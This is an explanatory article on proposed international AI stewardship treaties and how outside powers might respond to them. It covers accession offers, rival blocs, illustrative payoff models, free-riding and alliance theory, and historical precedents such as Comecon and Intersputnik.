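# Rival blocs against an international AI stewardship treaty, and accession offers as the response

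## What an AI stewardship treaty is and who might be left out

An AI stewardship treaty is a binding agreement by which governments jointly limit or oversee development of the most capable artificial intelligence. The term is a generic label, since no such treaty is in force. Researchers have written drafts with different purposes. Some would halt the most advanced work, while others would have governments carry it out together. The drafts tend to have a few founding members sign first, with the expectation that the rest of the world will join later. Founding members are the states that negotiate the original text, and they usually keep extra votes or seats.

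Suppose the United States, China and a dozen smaller states sign a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, and Russia does not. Russian laboratories may still lawfully train any model they have the chips for. Russia also gains some safety from the other states' restraint without accepting any limits itself, which is known as free-riding. It can ask to join later, stay out alone, or gather a rival bloc, a group of states that organises to compete with the treaty or defeat its purpose.

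Russia in this example represents any outside power, meaning a great power that is not a founding member and has the means to develop advanced AI or lead other states. The fear is that the founders would restrict themselves while a capable competitor remained unrestricted, perhaps with other states following it. The usual remedy is an accession offer, in which the members invite the outside power to join and offer it a package of votes, benefits, exemptions and guarantees.

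### How a treaty binds a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out most of the procedure for joining a treaty. A government that signs a treaty still subject to ratification endorses the text and must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, but the main obligations do not yet apply to it. The state consents to those obligations later by formally ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join by accession, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying, according to an encyclopedia entry on the convention.

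A treaty's obligations take effect when it enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for this, such as a minimum number of ratifications, and meeting it can take a long time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required thirty-five ratifications or accessions. It was signed on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, according to its entry in LegaCarta's treaty database.

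Under Articles 34 to 36 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty generally creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", one that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. A third state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but the parties may presume that it accepts a right until it indicates otherwise. The members of an AI treaty could therefore extend benefits to an outsider fairly freely, but could not impose the treaty's limits on it without its written consent.

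Customary law is one partial way around the rule. A practice can become customary law when enough states follow it because they think the law requires it, and it can then bind states that never joined the treaty. The United States and India are not parties to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, but both recognise parts of it as binding custom. A ban on large training runs would have no such custom behind it, at least at first, so a non-party (any state the treaty does not bind, whether hostile, indifferent or undecided) could ignore the ban without breaking any law.

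### Three founding groups and their outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The two countries would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says they may remain the only members.

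Countries other than the United States and China would be joining an arrangement already under way. An appendix outlines a path that Scher and colleagues call hypothetical. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state, moves on to secure communication channels and confidential yearly disclosures, and leads to limits and inspection methods that the two countries try out on each other first. Other states join along the way, using the first two countries' reporting formats as templates. The draft treaty's fifteen articles include one on withdrawal but none devoted to accession.

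Some powerful states might be missing at the start. Scher and colleagues say that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economic and military weight, will join only if membership serves their security and economic interests. This group includes Russia, France and the United Kingdom, and surely India as well. Scher and colleagues take no position on which of these states should sit on the Executive Council and leave that to bargaining. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three acquired them. Scher and colleagues cite these cases in a footnote to argue that an AI agreement could not allow even one such exception.

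How urgent the problem is depends on how far behind the outsider is in AI development. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they thought the next developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. These figures are rough, and nobody knows how far today's best systems are from superintelligence. If the estimates are right, any halt would need China, while the founders would have some time to persuade Russia or India to join.

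The philosopher William MacAskill starts from a different group. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note he describes as work in progress, he proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite organisation that the United States set up with a small group of partners in 1964. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Governments would build it through a joint organisation and agree to ban frontier training runs outside it.

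MacAskill names nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He picks the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because advanced chip manufacturing depends on them. He encourages China to join, but only as a non-founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Under his proposed voting shares, the United States would already hold a majority when China joined. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI.

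Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is an awkward case for both designs. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding members to improve the chance that China joins, though Taiwan could apply later. Scher and colleagues would have Taiwan stay a non-party but declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, much as it already does with the NPT. It admits international inspectors under the NPT through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is about the best that treaty law can offer, because China would never accept Taiwan's signature even though everyone needs its cooperation.

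MacAskill's design would probably leave out China, and possibly Russia. He lists as a drawback that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, which could lead to racing or conflict. The United States would also be an outsider for part of his plan, because he wants a small group of other democracies to form a coalition before any treaty exists and then negotiate with Washington as a bloc. Their levers could include withholding chipmaking machines from the United States, threatening to supply China instead, and building their own AGI programme on the model of Airbus. To Washington, such a coalition would look much like the rival bloc that a treaty's founders fear. MacAskill admits that many of the levers he lists are far outside what governments would consider today, but he expects that to change if they came to believe AGI was close.

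A third design begins without either of the leading AI powers. France, the United Kingdom, the wider European Union or any other willing states would form a coalition open to all countries and start to pool AI computing facilities under a common organisation. The first group could be as small as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Japan and South Korea could join early, and the eventual goal would be to bring in the United States and China. The case for a European start is that these countries have less adversarial relations with Washington and Beijing than the two have with each other, and that members get more leverage from their parts of the chip supply chain when they bargain together. The weakness is that most frontier development would at first happen outside the coalition, so the founders would have little of their own to limit and would still need to win over the United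 States and China.

China is a co-founder in MIRI's draft but joins later in MacAskill's, although China itself is the same in both. Which power is left outside the treaty therefore depends partly on whom the negotiators choose as founders.

### Why negotiators start small

The most obvious reason for a smaller group is that it can reach agreement faster, and Forethought cites Intelsat as evidence. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join eventually, but they want changes to the agreement to require the consent of only a few, so that it can keep up with the technology. By their account, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that trend held for ten years, the total reduction would be a factor of roughly 59,000. A treaty that waited as long for ratifications as the Vienna Convention did would have outdated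 limits by the time it entered into force.

Trust also matters to MacAskill. The Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and an AGI project would hold secrets that other states badly want to steal. Every extra member makes those secrets harder to keep. The American and Chinese founders of MIRI's coalition would lack such trust, so Scher and colleagues rely on verification instead, including checks by each country's own intelligence services. These checks are easier to design for two parties than for twenty.

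Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them using machines that come only from the Dutch company ASML, as MIRI notes. A handful of governments with influence over those firms could therefore decide who trains large models. MIRI's draft treaty openly uses this power in its first article, which reserves for parties the AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Countries that stayed out would lose their chip suppliers, even though the treaty would not legally bind them.

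These are good reasons, but they also create the risk. Founders who pick their partners by trust will leave out the power they trust least, which may well have the strongest AI programme outside the group. By the time they invite it, they have settled the limits and shared out the seats, and accession means accepting the text more or less as it stands. The founders' control of chips adds a grievance, because they are withholding chips from the outsider as well as deciding without it. If the outsider can make its own chips, it can also offer them to every other state the founders have turned away.

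Advocates of starting with a few states reply that the others will join anyway. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join a coalition that includes both the United States and China, drawn by the two countries' influence and by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, or pressured by sanctions where those fall short. On the forum LessWrong, eva b is less willing to assume this. She considers how a coalition that starts without wide participation could press others to join, and relies on trade restrictions and penalties that escalate in steps to full economic isolation.

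MIRI's *The Coalition* argues for the optimistic view that states will work with their rivals once they regard superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis were. It cites wartime precedents. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-old civil war to fight Japan. More than eighty partners joined the campaign against Islamic State between 2014 and 2019, and the United States and Iran were on the same side in Iraq.

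That condition matters a great deal. In each case the enemy was already holding territory and killing people, so no partner had to take the danger on another's word. The campaign against Islamic State is also a weaker precedent for membership than it appears, since Iran and Russia fought parallel campaigns and never joined the coalition. The equivalent for an AI treaty would be a power that keeps to the limits without signing. The founders might accept that, but the outside power would still have to believe in the danger.

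## Why an excluded power joins, stays out alone or builds a rival

An outside power can join the treaty, carry on alone or lead a rival bloc. Its choice depends only partly on whether it believes in the danger. A government that doubts the danger may still join if the terms are good, and one that fears it may refuse because it fears the founders more. The choice also depends on the share of benefits the members offer, the outsider's chance of building the most capable AI without them, the penalties for refusing, and the status it would have as a late joiner.

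### An illustrative payoff model

A simple model puts most of these considerations into one comparison. Let P be the prize, meaning the benefits of advanced AI if all goes well, and L the loss from a catastrophe. The members offer the outsider a share s of the prize. If it leads a rival bloc instead, it has a chance p of winning the whole prize but pays a penalty t, such as lost trade. The government also has a belief about the chance of catastrophe on each path, qJ if it joins and qR if it races at the head of a bloc. The two choices are then worth:

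Joining: (1 − qJ) × s × P − qJ × L

Rival bloc: (1 − qR) × p × P − qR × L − t

In this example, all the numbers are invented. P and L are 100, p is 0.3 and t is 10. A sceptical government puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if it leads a bloc and 1% if it joins the treaty. An offer of 15% of the prize is worth 0.99 × 15 − 1 = 13.85 to the government, while leading a bloc is worth 0.98 × 30 − 2 − 10 = 17.4, so it builds the bloc. If the members raise their offer to 20%, it joins, because joining is then worth 18.8. The break-even share is just under 19%.

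A worried government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% in a race and 5% inside the treaty. It values the rival bloc at −6 and the 15% share at 9.25, so it accepts the share.

The formula for staying out alone is the same as for the bloc, but the chance of winning is lower because the outsider has no partners to supply chips, money or engineers. The table sets that chance at 0.2 and leaves the penalty and the risk unchanged.

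| Government | Join for 15% | Join for 20% | Stay out alone | Lead a rival bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 13.85 | 18.8 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| Worried | 9.25 | 14 | −14 | −6 |

The founders can use higher penalties instead of a more generous offer. If they raise the penalty from 10 to 14, the bloc is worth 13.4 to the sceptic, which then accepts the original 15%. But if they penalise blocs and not lone outsiders, staying out alone is worth 17.6 to the sceptic, slightly more than leading a bloc and well above the value of the 15% offer.

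An offer is worth less to a power that fears the founders. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is only a 70% chance that the members will hand over the 20% they promise, and that otherwise it gets nothing. Its expected share falls to 14%, joining is worth 12.86, and it goes back to building a bloc. Status can have the same effect. If the sceptic's leaders would count the humiliation of junior membership as a loss of 5 points, the value of the 20% offer falls from 18.8 to 13.8. A promised share is easier to value if the states agree on it before anyone knows who would win.

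The model overvalues the rival bloc because it assumes that the leader keeps the whole prize, when partners would want a share. If the leader had to give them a third of the winnings, the bloc would be worth 7.6 to the sceptic, the same as staying out alone. A rival bloc therefore makes sense only when the partners improve the chance of winning by enough to make up for the share they take.

### Two published models of the same choice

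Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied whether two major powers would enter and keep an AI agreement. The guarantees in the title come from a processor built into AI chips, which could prove how someone had used a chip or make it refuse forbidden work. In their model, a treaty that both sides keep is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth more than 1, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state gains by breaking the treaty first only if:

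value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The treaty then holds unless the state that breaks it first has at least a 74% chance of winning. The 10% is partly their judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie reason that a race without coordination would be more dangerous than that.

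Aarne and Petrie treat joining the treaty as another round of the same game, except that one side may start well ahead. They say that, given plausible values, even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. Under their own example values, it would narrowly prefer to stay out. Winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the treaty and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9, so staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times as much as joining. The leader would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, which in this example would have to make the treaty about 8% more valuable to the leader. One of their printed formulas gives the risk above which no lead justifies racing as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but it should be 1 − 1/U. The correct threshold in their example is 33% rather than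 67%, so the error understates their case.

An outside power would often be the weaker side. With a 30% chance of winning, it could expect only 0.405 from a race in this model, so it would accept a treaty worth 1. But that treaty is very equal, as the report acknowledges, giving each side two-thirds of the value of winning. If the founders offered a late joiner 15% of that value, the treaty would be worth 0.225 to it and it would race. The hopeful result therefore depends heavily on terms that the founders may not offer.

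*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence as a game in which two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, while a state that pauses runs no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, can be much larger. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

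The result depends on C, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each will pause if it expects the other to, so either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

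They derive a threshold for each state. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival when:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, σ is the technological uncertainty, and r is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. Suppose two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Each will pause if the other does once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but will pause while the other races only once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those two ratios is the world of Trust, where a treaty that lets each side check on the other would help most.

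A weak outsider behaves differently. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning at equal effort, the laggard can raise its own chance from about 5% to about 19% by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. The leader pauses at any value of C, because it is almost certain to win anyway and racing only adds risk. This closely resembles the situation of founders who restrain themselves while a trailing power stays out.

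The laggard joins readily in one paper and races in the other because the two papers give it different rewards for holding back. Aarne and Petrie's treaty guarantees it an equal place, while a winner-takes-all moratorium gives it nothing unless it wins later. If the loser instead keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7), the laggard's threshold falls from 3.9 to about 2.4. A credible promise to share benefits with whoever comes second would lower the threshold in this way.

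Roussel and colleagues acknowledge two limits that are important for an outside power. They expect that with more players, pausing would be rational under a narrower range of conditions. They also give both states the same C and leave different beliefs about the danger to future work. They argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence is American or British, including opinion polls, a 2023 executive order and the founding of safety institutes. Twenty-eight countries did sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, though signing required very little of them.

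### Free-riding and self-enforcing agreements

Both models include only two states, so neither can show how a state might benefit from the restraint of many others without restraining itself. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem in environmental treaties. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) starts from the fact that no authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or remain in it. An agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that its members uphold it because doing so serves their own interests.

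*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out two tests economists use to judge whether an agreement is stable. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. The field's founding papers found that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries will join.

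A small example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Each of ten states can choose to hold back. A state that does so loses 10 but gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 4. If all ten held back, each would gain 40 − 10 = 30. Three states can make an agreement worthwhile, since each gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one of them left, the other two would each get 8 and lose 10, so they would give up too, and the state that left would lose its gain of 2. All three therefore stay. A fourth state already gets 12 without holding back and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 if it joined, so it stays out.

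If the benefit rises from 4 to 6, full cooperation would be worth 50 to each state, but two states can now make the agreement worthwhile by themselves and the third prefers to stay out. Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it. Deterring free-riders then takes stiff penalties, which governments often fail to carry out because they also hurt the states imposing them. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the number of states that can cooperate depends on the problem, with three countries being too many for some problems and 200 few enough for others.

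Trade sanctions against outsiders can make each state prefer to join as long as enough others do. The economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club with tariffs on non-members relies on the same effect. Barrett is less hopeful about payments, arguing that compensation alone has almost no effect on how much cooperation members can sustain when they must enforce the treaty themselves. But he thinks payments are often needed alongside sanctions, because it is unfair to punish a country that never had an interest in the treaty's aim.

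In the payoff model, even the worried government may free-ride if it thinks others will prevent a catastrophe. Suppose it stays out and runs a modest AI programme while the founders hold back. It believes this raises the chance of catastrophe only from 5% to 6%, and it still has a 20% chance of the prize. With no penalty, staying out is worth 12.8 to it, compared with 9.25 for joining. A penalty of 10 cuts the value of staying out to 2.8, which makes joining the better choice.

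The analogy with pollution may fail for AI, however. Each country's pollution cuts help somewhat whatever the rest do, but a single unrestrained superintelligence project could undo everyone else's restraint. If that is right, a capable outsider that races has no safety to free-ride on, and joining would greatly benefit both it and the founders. Scher and colleagues, who would allow no exceptions, take a similar view. A sceptical government would still expect to free-ride.

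### Why fear of the founders produces rivals

Unlike a free-rider, which wants the treaty to succeed without joining it, the leader of a rival bloc wants the treaty to fail, or at least to change. Theories of alliances explain this motive better than theories of pollution do. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that when one state or coalition gathers too much power, others unite to oppose it, which is called balancing. The opposite, siding with the stronger party, is called bandwagoning.

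Stephen Walt changed the theory by replacing power with threat. In *The origins of alliances*, he examined alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states allied against threatening powers more often than with them. Shared ideology and foreign aid mattered less. Walt considered a state more threatening if it was powerful, nearby, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile.

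Some founding groups would look much more threatening than others. MIRI's proposal has the United States and China stop their own most advanced work and let others check that they have stopped. An outsider might resent this, but the founders would not be building anything to use against it. MacAskill's proposal has a group of American allies build AGI together and forbid anyone else to try. China would have strong reason to see that as a threat, and balance-of-threat theory implies that it would look for partners. In both cases, the founders' control of chips would add to the threat.

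Walt's finding about aid also applies to the outsider's own recruiting. If the outsider attracts members by giving away chips and models, it may get many members with little commitment. Partners who fear the founders as much as it does will be more reliable.

This theory has limits. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states also side with the stronger party for what they can gain, and an accession offer relies on that motive. Walt's evidence comes from military alliances in a region where distance mattered, whereas AI could be dangerous from anywhere. Because the theory's definition of threat includes perceived intentions, an analyst can usually find a threat after an alliance has formed. The theory is more useful for showing the treaty's founders how they look to outsiders than for predicting which states will join a bloc.

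### Why powerful states work through groups

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, explain why a great power that dislikes a treaty often gathers a group instead of simply ignoring the treaty. Even powerful states gain support, resources and legitimacy by acting with others. Morse and Keohane use the term "contested multilateralism" for cases in which a dissatisfied coalition turns to another international body, old or new, whose rules conflict with those of the established one or change them significantly. The challengers may be members of the original body or outsiders.

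In their account, a coalition first fails to change an institution from within. If it has no workable alternative, nothing changes. If it has one, the institution's members would normally give way, because a competitor would reduce their authority. A contest becomes possible when the members do not believe the coalition's threat to use the alternative, or when someone with a veto blocks the concession.

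Disbelief is a real danger for an AI treaty, because an outsider has every reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone. Suppose the founders in the payoff model think the sceptic could not attract partners and so has only a 20% chance of winning. They would value its alternative at 7.6 and expect it to accept an offer of 10% of the prize, worth 8.9. The sceptic knows its bloc is worth 17.4 and would refuse, although a better offer might have suited both sides. A small council in which each founder holds a veto would add the other danger, since one founder could block the better offer.

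An outside power can work around a treaty it has not joined, as the United States did with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on an American tip, stopped a North Korean vessel carrying Scud-like missiles, but had to release it two days later because there was no lawful basis for seizing the cargo. The United States had never ratified the convention and could not easily have changed its text. In 2003 it formed the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The group relied partly on agreements with the countries where ships were registered, which made boarding easier. More than 100 states took part by November 2012, though China, Brazil, India and South Africa did not.

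Creating a rival institution need not lead to lasting hostility. Germany thought the International Energy Agency gave too much weight to fossil fuels, and led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. The older agency's secretariat and the United States resisted the move. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference. By January 2013 the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States, and the older agency had become more positive about renewables.

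Morse and Keohane's work is better evidence for the form that opposition takes than for how likely it is. They say they are not offering an explanatory theory, and they chose cases to illustrate their idea. A challenge took place in nearly all of those cases, so they cannot show how often a dissatisfied power complains but does nothing. None of the challengers expected to win a decisive technology by staying outside, either.

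### Whether a shared threat unites rivals

MIRI draws the opposite lesson from the history of alliances, arguing that rivals will unite against superintelligence. Its precedents also include Britain and France, which fought together in the Crimean War 39 years after Napoleon's defeat, and Russia and Japan, which were allies in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. The argument fits Walt's theory well if each government sees AI as the greatest threat. If an outside power thinks the founders are the greater threat, the theory points to a rival bloc.

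The main objection is that governments disagree about the danger. In MIRI's own account of a plausible future, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt about building it to hesitate. Other states range from supportive to openly hostile, and some of the hostile ones want the wealth and power that superintelligence might bring, whatever the risk. MIRI concludes that the coalition cannot deter such actors and must make it impossible for them to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. The coalition would then be acting against a sceptical outside power rather than inviting it to face a common enemy. This would make the founders look more threatening and give the outsider a reason to seek allies against them.

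MIRI grants that a critic could reasonably say the threat is unclear, not external or impossible to defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and hopes this will happen early enough. It may, but if a treaty has to wait until then, an outside power has time to build up its own programme and partners.

A government that does not expect humans to lose control of AI could still want limits on it, for fear of an AI that works perfectly and obeys a rival. Two leading powers might agree on a ban for that reason alone, and both would then want to keep the technology from everyone else. The same fear gives a third power reason to join if inspections apply to the founders too, or to race to develop AI itself if it suspects that the founders will keep the technology for themselves.

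Governments may not need to agree on very much, though. The sceptic in the payoff model turned down a 15% share when it put the risk of racing at 2%. If it raised that estimate to 5% and still put the risk of joining at 1%, its rival bloc would be worth 13.5 and it would accept the same offer. A government can put the risk of racing at 5% and still think MIRI is mostly wrong.

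## Parallel organisations: Comecon, Intersputnik and the lunar research station

A parallel organisation offers its members similar benefits to an existing body, but without that body's rules. It is the simplest thing for a rival bloc to build. An outside power that refuses to join the original body, or cannot, recruits states that already depend on it for protection, trade or credit. It supplies them with technology or money that they might otherwise have got from the original body's founders. At some point it writes a charter, which makes the group look less like a patron with clients. It also discourages its members from joining the original body, because a member with two suppliers can bargain with each by threatening to turn to the other.

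The Soviet Union twice set up a rival organisation, Comecon in answer to the Marshall Plan and Intersputnik in answer to the satellite organisation Intelsat. China and Russia have partly followed this pattern since 2021 with a planned research station on the Moon, and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025 may follow it too. Unlike an AI stewardship treaty, none of the projects that prompted these earlier rivals was meant to hold back a dangerous technology. The Marshall Plan could rebuild France whether or not Moscow took part, but a cap on training runs might not survive if a capable state ignored it. A kind of rival that did little harm in these cases could therefore still ruin an AI treaty.

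### The Marshall Plan and Comecon

In June 1947 the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, offered aid to rebuild Europe's economies after the war. The offer included the Soviet Union and the Eastern European states under its influence. Britain and France met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in Paris to discuss a reply. They wanted a joint European programme, which would have opened each country's economic plans to the others, while Molotov wanted each country to submit its own list of needs. He left on 2 July, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

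Czechoslovakia still wanted the money. On 4 July, two days after Molotov left, its government formally accepted an invitation to the follow-up conference, according to History Skills' *Why did the Soviet Union reject Marshall Aid?*. Stalin then told a Czechoslovak delegation in Moscow that he would regard attendance as a hostile act, and Czechoslovakia withdrew on 10 July, two days before the conference opened. Soviet pressure also kept Poland and Hungary away. History Skills' *Did the Marshall Plan really stop communism?* recounts that the sixteen states that did attend worked until 22 September and asked for about $22.4 billion over four years.

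Moscow still had to offer its followers something, and it began with trade agreements known as the Molotov Plan. These became the basis for Comecon, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, in January 1949. Lumen Learning's *The Marshall Plan and Molotov Plan* says only that the scheme "purported" to include Soviet subsidies. Comecon's founding members were the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Stalin had settled who would belong more than a decade before the members signed a charter in 1959.

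Historians disagree about whether Washington ever meant Moscow to accept Marshall aid. Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe put much of the blame for Europe's division on the Americans. They argue that American officials should have foreseen that using aid to draw Eastern Europe away from Moscow would alarm Stalin, and that a more flexible approach in Paris might have prevented two hostile blocs from forming. American planning gives their view some support. In May 1947 George Kennan's policy staff at the State Department advised framing the offer so that the Soviet satellites would either exclude themselves by refusing its conditions or loosen their economic ties to Moscow.

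Critics reply that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe leave out Germany and bring no new evidence from Soviet archives. Germany matters here because the plan tied Europe's recovery to Germany's, only two years after a war in which Germany had devastated the Soviet Union. Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky, whose work History Skills summarises, see the refusal as the natural response of a non-capitalist state trying to stay out of the capitalist world economy. If they are right, treating the Soviets more courteously in Paris would have done little to change their decision.

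Romanian documents published by the Wilson Center in *Romania and the Marshall Plan* show that American, British and French diplomats worked to bring Eastern European countries into the plan, even as Romania was coming under Soviet control. That suggests the offer to Eastern Europe was sincere, but it also means Stalin was right to think that the West was courting his followers. Washington may well have wanted Czechoslovakia and Romania in the plan without the Soviet Union. The question is less settled than it might seem, because few of the many books on the Marshall Plan deal with the invitation to the East, as the Wilson Center points out.

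Moscow was invited to join the Marshall Plan, so exclusion in the ordinary sense did not cause Comecon. The rivalry was also older than the plan. Moscow had already opposed the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and in March 1947 President Truman had promised support to countries resisting communism. But the Marshall Plan's offer of aid made the rivalry worse. The historian Adam Ulam, quoted by RealClearHistory (2023), wrote that with the Marshall Plan "the cold war assumes the character of position warfare". The former allies went from quarrelling over particular issues to attacking each other's entire foreign policy.

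According to Lumen Learning, Stalin feared that economic ties with the West would let Eastern European countries escape his control. Moscow could see an accession offer of cheap chips and AI services to Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan the same way, however generous its terms. The treaty's founders might do better to settle terms with Moscow before they approach its neighbours, although that would give Moscow a say over countries that may want to join without Russia.

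Comecon did little damage to the Marshall Plan. The United States still provided about $13 billion, and Soviet participation might have made Congress less likely to approve the money. The countries that Moscow kept out of the plan suffered most of the harm.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat is the model for MacAskill's proposed AGI project, so the Soviet response to it is especially relevant here. The United States could have built a global satellite network alone. It chose to work with other countries mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In August 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up the network with foreign partners. Within a month the government had decided to leave the United Nations and developing countries out of the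 talks, because it feared that Moscow would deliberately delay UN negotiations and expected developing countries to demand one vote per state.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. The agreements gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which inflated the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. According to Forethought, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes.

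Later members together could hold no more than 17% of the votes. As they joined, every founder's share would shrink in the same proportion, so no founder could lose more than 17% of its original share. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% and therefore a permanent veto. The published starting share of 60.1% doesn't quite fit that figure, because 60.1% × 0.83 is only 49.9%. Other histories put the starting share at 61%, which would leave 50.6%, so the 60.1% is probably a slip.

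The Americans held a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed at least some European support. For some decisions, such as those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The three non-European allies could then supply all of it, so the Europeans could not block these decisions permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

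The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough, so they bargained as a group and accepted these terms as the best deal available. They also got a promise that the members would negotiate permanent agreements later. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink by then, and the American negotiators tried to put off the date as long as they could.

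The members kept the promise and opened talks on the definitive agreements in February 1969. The agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American share at 40% however much of the system the country used, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional systems. This is one of the more encouraging precedents for an outside power worried about joining on poor terms, because the strongest founder gave up its majority, although it made that concession to allies already inside the organisation.

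The Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik in 1968 and set it up in 1971 with eight other communist states, including Poland, Mongolia and Cuba. It gave each member one vote, deliberately unlike Intelsat. Few other countries joined, while Intelsat had about eighty members when its definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Moscow joined Intelsat around 1991, as the Cold War was ending and some 27 years after the founders had signed.

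The Americans had kept Moscow out of the original talks, but it could still join because the founders had committed themselves to a single system open to all states. Membership would have offered it little, however. As a late joiner under the interim rules, the Soviet Union would have shared the 17% reserved for newcomers with every other newcomer, and its share would have been small anyway because most of its long-distance communications were domestic. Forethought gives the same reason for the Soviet Union's weak interest in any international system. The country had also launched its own communications satellite in 1965. Better voting terms might have tempted Moscow, but the rivalry and its limited foreign traffic explain much of why it waited.

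Intelsat's main competition came from its own members, and Intersputnik was never much of a threat. In 1965 the American government barred launches from the United States of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and for years Europe had no suitable rocket of its own. An American rocket did, however, launch a Franco-German satellite in 1974. Europe developed its own launcher, Ariane, in 1979, and the first satellite of the European regional system Eutelsat went up in 1983. The following year President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat as well. Fibre-optic cables took much of the remaining telephone traffic, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

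Control of launches therefore restrained states friendly to the founders for roughly fifteen years, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which had its own rockets. Control of chips could work in much the same way. It would most constrain states that cannot make their own chips, even if those are not the states that worry the treaty's founders.

### The Artemis Accords and the lunar research station

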